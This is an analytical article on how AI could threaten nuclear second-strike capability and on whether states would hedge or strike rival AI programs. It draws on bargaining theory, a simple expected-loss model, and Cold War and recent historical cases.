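# Guaranteed nuclear retaliation as an alternative to attacking rival AI programs

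## Secure nuclear retaliation and how AI might threaten it

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat works only if enough of the defender's nuclear weapons can survive the attack. A rival might hope to strike first and escape punishment if it could destroy the whole arsenal in the first hour of a war, but not if some of the defender's submarines would still be at sea after the worst attack anyone could mount. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. A disarming strike, also called counterforce, is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

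For most of the Cold War, nearly all analysts thought that a rich, technically advanced state could always keep a second strike. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD*, explains that warheads were plentiful and enormously destructive, submarines hid easily, concrete protected missiles on land, and missile defences did not work well against an opponent who adapted to them. Tens or low hundreds of surviving warheads could wreck a society. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that Russia had about 1,600 warheads on its long-range missiles in January 2026. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 80. When two states can each wreck the other's society even after being struck first, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

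A state that lost its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would also lose protection against pressure from stronger rivals. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this protection in a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on matters Russian leaders consider vital, because pushing further risks nuclear war.

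### What has to survive

Nuclear states spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher, each hard to destroy for a different reason. Silos are hardened underground tubes for land-based missiles. An attacker knows where they are but needs almost a direct hit to destroy each one, and their missiles can launch faster than any others. The United States has 400 of these missiles, each with a single warhead. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles between concealed spots. Russia and China use them, but the United States does not, which Winter-Levy attributes to the public's likely horror at nuclear weapons on the highway.

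Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks almost all radar and the boats make very little noise. The United States keeps about 970 warheads on roughly a dozen armed submarines, or 80 to 100 each, so missing even one could defeat an attacker's plan. Britain relies on submarines alone. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but they can take off at the first alarm and, unlike missiles, turn back. The American combination of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers is called the triad.

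These weapons can deter an attack only if someone can order their use. Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, people, procedures and communications through which a state decides on a launch and orders it. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of missile engines, radars track the missiles, command posts on the ground and in the air collect the reports, and radio links carry orders to the crews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) reports that, by some estimates, US nuclear command and control comprises more than 200 separate systems.

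A nuclear command system must deliver an authorised launch order in the middle of a nuclear war and prevent any launch without one. These requirements are in tension. American law addresses the second by allowing only the president to authorise nuclear use, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) sets out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, this rule is partly a guard against rogue commanders and against mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers. But it also means that one death or one broken connection might delay retaliation when every minute counts. A decapitation attack exploits this weakness by killing a state's leaders or cutting their communications so that they cannot order a launch.

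### Three ways around a second strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani identify three ways AI might prevent a second strike: finding and destroying the weapons, disabling the command system, and intercepting the missiles that survive.

AI could help an attacker find the weapons because it is already good at recognizing patterns in large amounts of data. To find submarines, software might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects wakes. A program trained on photographs of truck-mounted missile launchers could narrow the area where each might be hiding. In most public models, the attacker blankets that area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area requires fewer of them.

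*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives an example in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Ten years at that rate would bring a century's worth of progress, so by 2040 navies would have sensors otherwise expected around 2130. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to replace its present missile boats. The Navy would have designed the last of them to hide from the sensors expected at the end of its service life, around 2080. Before its first deployment, detection would already be fifty years beyond that level. The factor of ten is assumed, and Pruet and colleagues decline to predict dates. Their example also speeds up only the searcher, though the same kind of research could produce quieter submarines and better decoys. It does show why a government that buys submarines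 decades ahead might worry well before anyone has built the sensor.

An attack on nuclear command aims to stop the launch order while leaving the weapons intact. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to contribute to such an attack through cyber operations. An intruder in a rival's network might blind its early-warning systems or delay a launch order, and even a delay would give the attacker more time to hunt submarines and missile trucks. An attacker could also kill the leaders who give the order. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib consider a president killed by drones under the control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They point out that the United States might then be less able to launch until it was clear who had succeeded to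 command.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and it can release cheap decoys alongside its warheads. AI might help defenders tell the decoys from the warheads, and it might also make interceptors cheaper. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to cancel it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the spending race. If AI did most of the design and engineering work and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the defence would win it. These figures are illustrations, and no one has built interceptors for anything close to $100,000.

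The three methods reinforce one another. If an attack left Russia with 80 warheads and interceptors stopped three-quarters of them, 20 would arrive, which would still be a catastrophe. Delaying the launch order first would give the attacker more time to reduce the 80. Many specialists doubt that AI could bring the number of arriving warheads close to zero, but governments have to plan before anyone settles the question.

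### Prevention, preemption and belief

A state that fears for its arsenal may consider striking first, either preventively or preemptively. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. Bombing a rival's data centres in peacetime because the AI inside them might locate every submarine five years from now would be preventive. Firing at the rival's missile bases because its crews seemed to be preparing a launch would be preemptive. A preventive attacker acts on a forecast and has months to think, whereas a preemptive attacker acts on its reading of what the rival is doing now and may have only hours. Cold War strategists feared preemptive attacks most. Glaser lists among their main findings that all-out nuclear war was most likely to begin when one country believed that another was preparing a large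 strike and attacked to protect itself.

A state could take preventive action against a rival's AI program without bombing it. Pimpale lists disrupting the rival's supply chain, corrupting its training data and sabotaging the computing runs that produce new models. He adds that direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war, and that a state would have to take any of these measures early, before the rival had trained the systems that mattered.

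In every such case, a leader acts on a belief about the balance of forces that is hard to check. No state can rehearse a disarming strike against another's real submarines, or test malware on its real launch network, without seeming to begin the attack. Rivals would also be unable to see much of the relevant progress. Winter-Levy notes that a fleet of new sensors or interceptors would show up in satellite photographs, but software that extracted more information from pictures the United States already collects would not. A rival could lose its second-strike capability without knowing it, or wrongly conclude that it had lost it, and either error would be equally hard to correct.

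Political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that people often think a new technology is more effective than it is, which is another reason to expect states to overestimate the threat from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he is concerned mainly with militaries that trust their own algorithms too much, but a frightened rival can overrate those algorithms too. Pimpale expects the consequences to come before the capability, because states that merely believed in the threat would have reason to enlarge their arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning.

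A first strike does not have to be perfect for other countries to fear it. Many academic theorists hold that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is useless, since the remaining weapons would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty. A Russian or Chinese planner who takes that policy seriously has reason to worry about AI that would make an American strike more likely to succeed, even if success remained uncertain.

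### The ladder of hedges

Instead of attacking a rival's AI program, a state can hedge by adopting measures that keep its own nuclear retaliation certain without striking the rival's territory. These hedges range roughly from ones that mainly cost money to ones that reduce the state's control over whether a nuclear war begins. Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second strike to take fewer risks with automation, and vulnerable states such as North Korea or Pakistan to be more tempted. His prediction is theoretical, since there is little evidence from militaries so far either way.

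The least drastic way for a state to protect its ability to retaliate is to build more weapons and hide them better. It can add silos and submarines, hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, and drive its launchers faster. An attacker must then find and hit more places at the same moment, and several of these measures need no advanced technology. These measures have almost no drawbacks, although a speeding launcher is more likely to crash, and a submarine that cuts its radio traffic to avoid detection is harder to reach, even with an order to call off a launch. Pimpale doubts that numbers alone would protect a state for long against a rival far ahead in AI, because each new silo might cost more than the missile or interceptor needed to counter it.

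The next option is hardened command. Lalwani mentions bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit, and states also keep airborne command posts and duplicate networks that run on different frequencies and software. This is the only option that increases human control. It makes the leader more likely to be alive, informed and able to order a launch or withhold one, though it does not help if the leader dies on the way to the bunker.

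Predelegation gives officers below the head of state advance authority to launch, so killing the president or cutting off the president's communications no longer prevents retaliation. It also means that several people can start a nuclear war, perhaps because of a false report and with no one to consult. Britain has a more limited arrangement, in which the prime minister decides in advance how to respond and a submarine commander judges whether a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. After concluding that it has, the commander opens a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have left instructions to retaliate.

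Launch on warning means launching after the state detects an incoming attack but before the warheads land, so that a disarming strike hits empty silos. Unlike predelegation, it leaves the decision to the head of state, but that decision rests on sensor readings, with no explosion to confirm them. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimate that an American president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. China, with about 620 warheads against America's 3,700 usable ones, may be moving toward launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda cite the US Defense Department's assessment that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

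A further step is conditional automation, or a dead hand, in which a machine wholly or partly takes over ordering retaliation when leaders no longer can. The best-known example is Russia's Perimeter, although by most accounts it ultimately passes authority to human officers. Goldstein and Salib imagine a stricter version that would launch automatically unless someone cancelled the sequence with a cryptographic code at regular intervals. No assassination or cyberattack on the leadership could then prevent retaliation. But a broken link, which prevents a launch in an ordinary system, would cause one here, as would a lost code or a dead operator. People would still choose the launch conditions beforehand, but no one would judge whether they had actually been met. Nuclear states do not appear to have given AI any such role. Kristensen and Korda describe the prevailing assumption that it serves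 mainly in support jobs such as predictive maintenance and training simulators.

The threat at the top of Goldstein and Salib's ladder involves no targets. A weak state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate all of it there if a rival moved to destroy the state. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, a climate collapse that would also harm the attacker. Missile defence would be useless because the plan uses no missiles. Leaders could still decide for themselves whether to detonate the stockpile, but they could not retaliate on a small scale, spare neutral countries or spare their own people. The whole deterrent would also be in one place, and a rival able to find submarines might find it too. A state worried about that could connect the stockpile to an automatic trigger, but it would then run the risks of a dead hand, with a far larger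 explosion if the trigger fired.

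## When a state that fears disarmament strikes first and when it protects its arsenal

A government that feared for its arsenal would have to weigh the downsides of protecting it against the downsides of attacking the rival AI program. Political scientists have closely studied the choice to attack, asking why a state would start a war now to avoid being weaker later, when the fighting would hurt both countries.

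### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Suppose two states disagree over something worth 100 to each of them. One has a 30 percent chance of winning a war, in which each side would lose 10 from the fighting. That state can expect 20 from war and its opponent 60, so both would do better with any settlement that gives the weaker state between 20 and 40. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such settlements exist in most disputes, so explaining a war between rational governments requires showing what kept them from settling. He found two convincing explanations. One is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. The other is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make others believe that it will keep a bargain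 because it would later gain by breaking it.

Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. The usual explanation, that a declining state attacks because it expects its rival to attack later, leaves out the rising state's interests. The rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so it should offer concessions large enough to prevent one. But most of those concessions would come later, when it will be strong enough to withdraw them.

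*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) analyses the same situation. In an example with invented numbers, two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The rising state's chance of winning a war is 30 percent now and will be 70 percent from next year on, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of the benefits. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 percent of the remaining 90, or 63 a year. If it waits, the rising state could expect 63 a year from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves the declining state 37.

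Both states would prefer a deal in which the declining state kept 65 a year forever. The declining state would get slightly more than it could by fighting, and the rising state would get 35 instead of the 27 it could expect from a war now. But next year the rising state could demand 63, and no court or police force could make it settle for 35. The rising state could hand over the whole 100 in the first year, but that would not make up for the decades in which the declining state would get only 37. The declining state attacks because it foresees this.

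For states that value the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.1, so the left side is 0.36 and the condition is easily met. If the rising state's chance increased only to 40 percent, the declining state could still expect 64 after waiting, and it would not fight. A slow rise also makes war less likely, because the rising state has more years to offer concessions in exchange for peace. Inequality alone does not cause this kind of war, since two states that expect an unequal balance of power to last can agree to divide the benefits unequally.

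The condition can never hold if d is one half or more, because Δ cannot exceed 1. A government that expected a war to destroy at least half of what it was fighting over would not have this reason to start one. A nuclear exchange could easily be that destructive, so the argument for preventive war against a nuclear-armed rival depends heavily on the rival not responding with nuclear weapons.

Fearon stresses that a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil. Similarly, a state that lost its second-strike capability might never suffer a nuclear attack, but it would have to accept demands it can refuse today.

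German leaders before the First World War feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would do so anyway. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July 1914 crisis that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them much more willing to risk war over a quarrel that had other causes. A nuclear state that expected to lose its deterrent might likewise take greater risks in a crisis over Taiwan or Ukraine without planning a surprise attack.

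A rising state can avert a preventive war by giving up or limiting some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they gained territory and let their rivals gain some too. Fearon also notes that a preventive war would be unnecessary if the declining state could commit itself to fight later instead of yielding to larger demands, because its bargaining position would then not get worse. Guaranteed retaliation would provide part of that commitment by making a nuclear response to a disarming strike nearly certain. It would protect the state's survival better than its lesser interests, since nobody would believe that a state would fire its missiles over a fishing dispute.

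The rising state could also try to reassure its rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find this hard in the worst case, where everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain the capability. Breaking a public pledge would damage a government's reputation, but it might accept that damage in return for a decisive advantage. New leaders could abandon the pledge, or the same leaders could want more once they were able to get it. If rivals doubted that the capability was possible, or that the United States would use it against them, more modest measures might be enough to keep them from attacking.

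### Acting on incomplete evidence

In Powell's example the rising state grows stronger whatever anyone does, as a country might through faster economic growth. A government, however, has to choose to start a weapons program. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) builds a theory of preventive war around that choice. If the declining state could see every program from the start, it could threaten to attack any that would shift the balance too far. The other state would expect to pay for the weapons and then lose them in a war, so it would not begin. But a state that might be able to hide a program could hope to finish it undetected, and a rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence.

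A preventive attack makes sense under this theory only if a state expects to lose more from the shift in power than from the war. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, use this condition to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 but not North Korea, although only North Korea had a nuclear weapons program. Washington expected an easy war with Iraq, as in 1991, and thought it could not remove Saddam Hussein once he had nuclear weapons. North Korea could inflict heavy damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons would also shift power less there, because the United States already had few good military options against North Korea.

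The timing of the invasion of Iraq depended on uncertainty. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration had less confidence that its intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their results were ambiguous. Debs and Monteiro say the United States applied the "one percent doctrine," a view attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney that the government should treat an unlikely but disastrous event as if it were certain. After the invasion, it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

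David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks a theory that assumes rational governments cannot fully explain the Iraq War. He argues that American officials did not seek the best information on what the war would cost and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programs. Debs and Monteiro reply that their theory takes leaders' fears as given and explains only how leaders weigh the risks. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. Officials who underestimate the cost of a war and exaggerate the danger can meet the theory's condition for attacking even when accurate estimates would not.

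Iran shows how much the decision to strike depends on estimates of the danger and the cost. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro argued against a strike on its nuclear sites, some of which lay near cities or deep underground. They thought an attack would be costly and would probably not end the program, and that American and Israeli nuclear forces would limit what Iran could gain from a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Their leaders evidently judged either the danger or the cost differently.

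Uncertainty can make an attack more or less likely. When a state can't tell whether a rival is secretly building a new capability, it is harder to deter the rival by threatening the program, and attacking on thin evidence becomes more tempting. Doubt about whether the capability would work reduces the expected shift in power, which weakens the reason to attack. AI that might disarm a nuclear state raises both doubts, because rivals would find it hard to observe and nobody could test it fully in advance.

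### A model with three choices

The declining state discussed so far could only attack or accept its decline. Powell describes another cause of war that is closer to the choice a frightened nuclear state would face. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a successful war would end that expense. If war would destroy less than the two states together spend on deterring each other, at least one of them may prefer to fight, even if neither is rising. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

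A simple model can add the hedge as a third choice. The model is this reference's own, and its numbers are illustrations with no evidence behind them. Let p be the chance that the rival gains the ability to disarm the state, and L the loss if it does. A strike on the rival's program costs C, including whatever retaliation follows, and has a chance s of preventing the capability. A hedge costs K and has a chance h of holding, which means that the state could still retaliate even after the rival gained the capability. The hedge also creates a yearly chance a of a catastrophic accident, such as a mistaken launch, over T years, with damage D. The expected losses are:

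- Do nothing: pL
- Strike: C + (1 − s)pL
- Hedge: K + (1 − h)pL + aTD

The state strikes rather than hedges only if (s − h)pL > C − K − aTD. The left side is the extra protection a strike gives over a hedge, and the right side is its extra cost. The term aTD is an approximation that works when accidents are rare.

If p = 0.3, L = 100, s = 0.5, K = 5 and aTD = 2, doing nothing has an expected loss of 30. The value of aTD could come from a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, over 20 years, of an accident that does 1,000 in damage. If the strike itself brings a loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear response that would add a loss of 300, C is 40. If the hedge is also good, with h = 0.8, the strike's expected loss is 40 + 15 = 55 and the hedge's is 5 + 6 + 2 = 13, so the state hedges. If instead the rival would not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so that C is 10, and the hedge is poor, with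 h = 0.1, the strike's expected loss falls to 25 and the hedge's rises to 34, so the state strikes. The table also shows the other two combinations of C and h.

| Cost of strike (C) | Chance the hedge holds (h) | Do nothing | Strike | Hedge | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 30 | 55 | 13 | Hedge |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 | 25 | 34 | Strike |
| 10 | 0.8 | 30 | 25 | 13 | Hedge |
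| 40 | 0.1 | 30 | 55 | 34 | Do nothing |

A strike can save the state at most spL, which is 15 here, so a state that expects to lose more than that by striking will not attack, however bad its hedges are. If its hedge is also poor, it does best to do nothing. A hedge replaces an attack only when the attack would otherwise have been worth making. When the loss from striking, C, is 10, the hedge must work more than 40 percent of the time to be the better choice.

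These are leaders' beliefs, and panic may distort them. Under the one percent doctrine, a government would treat p as 1. Its expected loss would then be 100 if it did nothing, 90 if it struck with C at 40, and 97 with the poor hedge. If it had only the poor hedge, it would attack, although at p = 0.3 it would have done nothing. With a good hedge the loss would be only 27, so the hedge would remain by far the best choice. Giving a panicking government a hedge that its leaders trust may therefore do more to prevent an attack than trying again to persuade them that the threat is unlikely.

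In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that leaders would have good reason to trust a hedge. A disarming strike would need an enormous number of things to go right at once without a rehearsal, and the defender could respond with random movements and systems cut off from outside networks. This implies a high h, and he concludes that fear of being disarmed does not justify an attack on AI development. In the same collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses, as Pimpale does, that leaders will act on what they believe. Both can be right, because a president who has just read an alarming intelligence report might believe h is low even if it is high.

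Accident risk can also change the result. If the yearly chance of an accident were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, aTD would be 20, and even the good hedge would have an expected loss of 31, slightly worse than doing nothing. Nobody can measure this chance directly, since no state has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake. Accident risk also means that the most certain form of retaliation may not be the best. Raising h from 0.8 to 0.95 would reduce the expected loss by 4.5, but a dead hand that did so while increasing the accident risk tenfold would add 18. D should also include the harm to other countries, which a government thinking only of its own population would leave out.

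### Time, delay and the rival's reaction

The model assumes a state can have a hedge immediately, but in practice the rival's capability might arrive first. If a hedge with h = 0.8 had only an even chance of being ready in time, it would hold 40 percent of the time, and with C at 10 it would be no better than a strike. A new class of submarines takes many years to design and build, whereas a head of state could predelegate launch authority in an afternoon. A state that believed it had little time would therefore tend towards hedges that weaken its control over its own weapons. Rapid progress by the rival, which makes bargaining fail in Powell's theory, also makes the safer hedges less useful.

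A strike may also work only for a while. If the rival rebuilt, the attacker would have to strike again, and three strikes at a loss of 10 each would equal the expected loss from doing nothing. Later strikes would probably be harder, since the rival would have moved its equipment or put it underground. An attack might also persuade an undecided government to build the capability as fast as it could. If the strike worked half the time but raised p from 0.3 to 0.5 when it failed, the attacker's expected loss would rise from 25 to 35, which is worse than the 30 from leaving the rival alone. A strike that only delays the rival is more valuable to a state that uses the delay to finish a hedge.

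A state can also do both. If the two measures succeed or fail independently, the expected loss is C + K + (1 − s)(1 − h)pL + aTD. This comes to 50 in the first worked case and 30.5 in the second, so one measure alone is better in each. The result can differ for attacks other than bombing raids. Suppose that secret sabotage added a loss of only 2 and still worked half the time. A state with a good hedge would lose 13 by hedging alone and 12 by adding sabotage. The difference is small, but sabotage is still the better choice, so a good hedge can remove the reason for an attack that brings the attacker large losses without removing the reason for one that brings small losses.

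The model assumes the rival never reacts, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival will also use sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as players that respond to each other. In its basic game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Root finds a possible basis for cooperation when both countries face growing shared dangers, such as the misuse of AI or its spread to others. A government that expects to lose little from sabotage may therefore lose much more once the other government retaliates in kind.

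The rival might also react to the hedge itself. Fearon compares two states to gunslingers when each would gain by attacking first. Each gunslinger would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Fearon shows that no peaceful arrangement between states will hold if the advantage of attacking first, measured as the difference in the chance of winning, exceeds the combined costs of war. Bunkers, decoys and better-hidden submarines reduce what a rival could gain by attacking first. More accurate missiles on higher alert may do the same, but they could also be preparations for a first strike. In a more extreme example, Fearon's 2025 chapter suggests that a state facing very good missile defences might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, and the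 rival might then have to decide what to do if it discovered one.

To a rival, even a harmless hedge is a shift in power, because it takes away an advantage the rival was about to gain. A rival that wanted the advantage might attack before the hedge was ready. In the first worked case, if such a war meant a loss of 300, a 6 percent chance that the hedge provoked it would make hedging worse than doing nothing. But the history Fearon reviews suggests that this would rarely happen without a crisis. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed that attacking first brought great advantages, they did not conclude that they had to attack whatever happened. They had lived for years with the same armies and railways. The belief made their quarrel harder to settle once it had begun, and a half-finished hedge would probably also be most dangerous during a crisis.

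## What nuclear states did when they feared a disarming strike

Several nuclear states have had to choose between attacking a rival's weapons program and protecting their own forces. The United States faced this choice first. It was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials had always known their advantage would not last.

### The American debate on preventive war

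The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in Washington from 1945 until late 1954. Supporters of such a war reasoned much as Powell's declining state does. They argued that the Soviet Union would soon be able to devastate American cities, which would make its demands harder to resist, so the United States should force a showdown while it could still win.

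The Soviet test made this argument more urgent. In April 1950 President Truman's advisers completed NSC 68, a review of American strategy. They estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954 and could then do grave damage in a surprise attack. They considered a preventive war but advised against it. They doubted that atomic bombing would make Moscow surrender, expected Soviet armies to take most of Europe and Asia in response, and thought many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. A year earlier, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded that even dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war.

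Some officials continued to argue publicly for preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that Americans should become "aggressors for peace", and the administration disowned the idea. Days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

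A more serious proposal came in 1954, after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this would betray the country's founding principles. President Eisenhower had raised the idea himself in 1953, but the next year he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left them a starving territory without a government, from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of 1954, official US policy was to reject preventive war.

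The United States decided against attacking in 1954, before it had a secure second strike. Its bombers stood in the open on a limited number of bases, and its first missile submarine was six years away. Leaders rejected the attack because they expected it to fail or to produce a ruinous victory, not because they could rely on guaranteed retaliation instead. The country was still vulnerable afterwards. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) claims more broadly that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war thought nuclear dominance was achievable or safe. The paper argues against current American nuclear policy, but the decision of 1954 fits this claim well.

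### How the United States protected its arsenal

In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the Air Force, explained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* why a large arsenal did not guarantee retaliation. The country must be able to afford to keep its force ready for years. After an attack, enough of the force must survive, receive the order, reach enemy territory with the fuel it has, get past air defences and destroy targets that the enemy has sheltered. If a bomber had a 70 percent chance of completing each of the five wartime steps, a figure invented here for illustration, about one bomber in six would complete its mission. The number of bombers before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how many would retaliate after one.

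Some of the remedies were already under way when he wrote. The Navy had begun work in 1956 on Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 carrying 16 missiles. The Air Force's Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that could wait in a hardened silo and launch within minutes, went on alert in October 1962. Both made a disarming strike much harder without requiring the president to give up any authority.

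The bombers needed protection sooner, so from 1961 the Air Force kept about a dozen armed B-52s in the air at all times, where an attack on their bases would miss them. In January 1966 one of them collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain. Four hydrogen bombs fell, and the conventional explosive in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland with four bombs on board, and the Air Force ended the armed flights. By then it had a thousand Minuteman missiles and the Navy had 41 Polaris submarines, so the flights added much less protection than in 1961 but carried the same risk of a crash.

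Eisenhower also used predelegation. In 1957 he approved advance authority for senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they had no time or means to reach him. They had detailed instructions by the end of 1959. He kept the arrangement secret and worried in private that someone further down the chain of command would do something foolish. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the authority in place. Johnson renewed it in 1964 and narrowed it in 1968.

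Predelegation began as an emergency measure three years before the first Polaris patrol. By the mid-1960s, Polaris and Minuteman had made a successful disarming strike far less likely, but the commanders still had their instructions. A state that gives up some control over its weapons as a stopgap may therefore run the added risk for much longer than it planned.

### China as a target, 1963 to 1969

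While it was building these forces, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program. Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China would become bolder throughout Asia. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join in action against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials meanwhile studied air raids, sabotage teams and attacks by forces from Taiwan.

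A State Department study of April 1964 concluded that attacking China's nuclear program would probably only delay it, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In September, Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Nobody in Washington expected China to be able to disarm the United States. American leaders accepted the shift in power because it was small, as Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict.

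The Soviet Union had more to fear, since it shared a long border with China and fought Chinese troops there in March 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but had few weapons that could reach Soviet cities. Its leaders left Beijing, put their forces on alert and agreed to border talks, which opened in October. The Soviet Union never attacked, and historians disagree about whether it seriously considered doing so or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. The episode is the closest any nuclear state is known to have come to a preventive attack on another's arsenal, and the hints alone may have been enough to bring China to the talks.

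### Soviet fears and Chinese silos

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared an attack on their command system. NATO planned to base American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet officials believed these could hit Moscow within about ten minutes. The United States said the missiles' range was too short. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYAN, in which officers abroad watched for signs of a coming nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, many of them reported signs they did not find alarming, because Moscow had asked for such reports.

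Soviet war plans allowed a first strike if an attack seemed certain, so these reports could have contributed to a preemptive attack. The leaders instead hedged, partly with the Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985. They also negotiated, and a 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershings. How close the two sides came to war is still disputed. An official American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger during a NATO exercise in November 1983. Some historians, however, find little sign in Soviet records that the Kremlin expected an attack.

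China's recent expansion also looks like a hedge against a disarming strike, although its government has not explained it. China kept a small arsenal for decades, but in 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found three new fields with about 300 missile silos in total. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, report that the Pentagon expects the country's arsenal of about 620 warheads to pass 1,000 by 2030. The present figure is uncertain, because Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Chinese officials call the American reports exaggerated but have not denied building the silos, which they have barely acknowledged.

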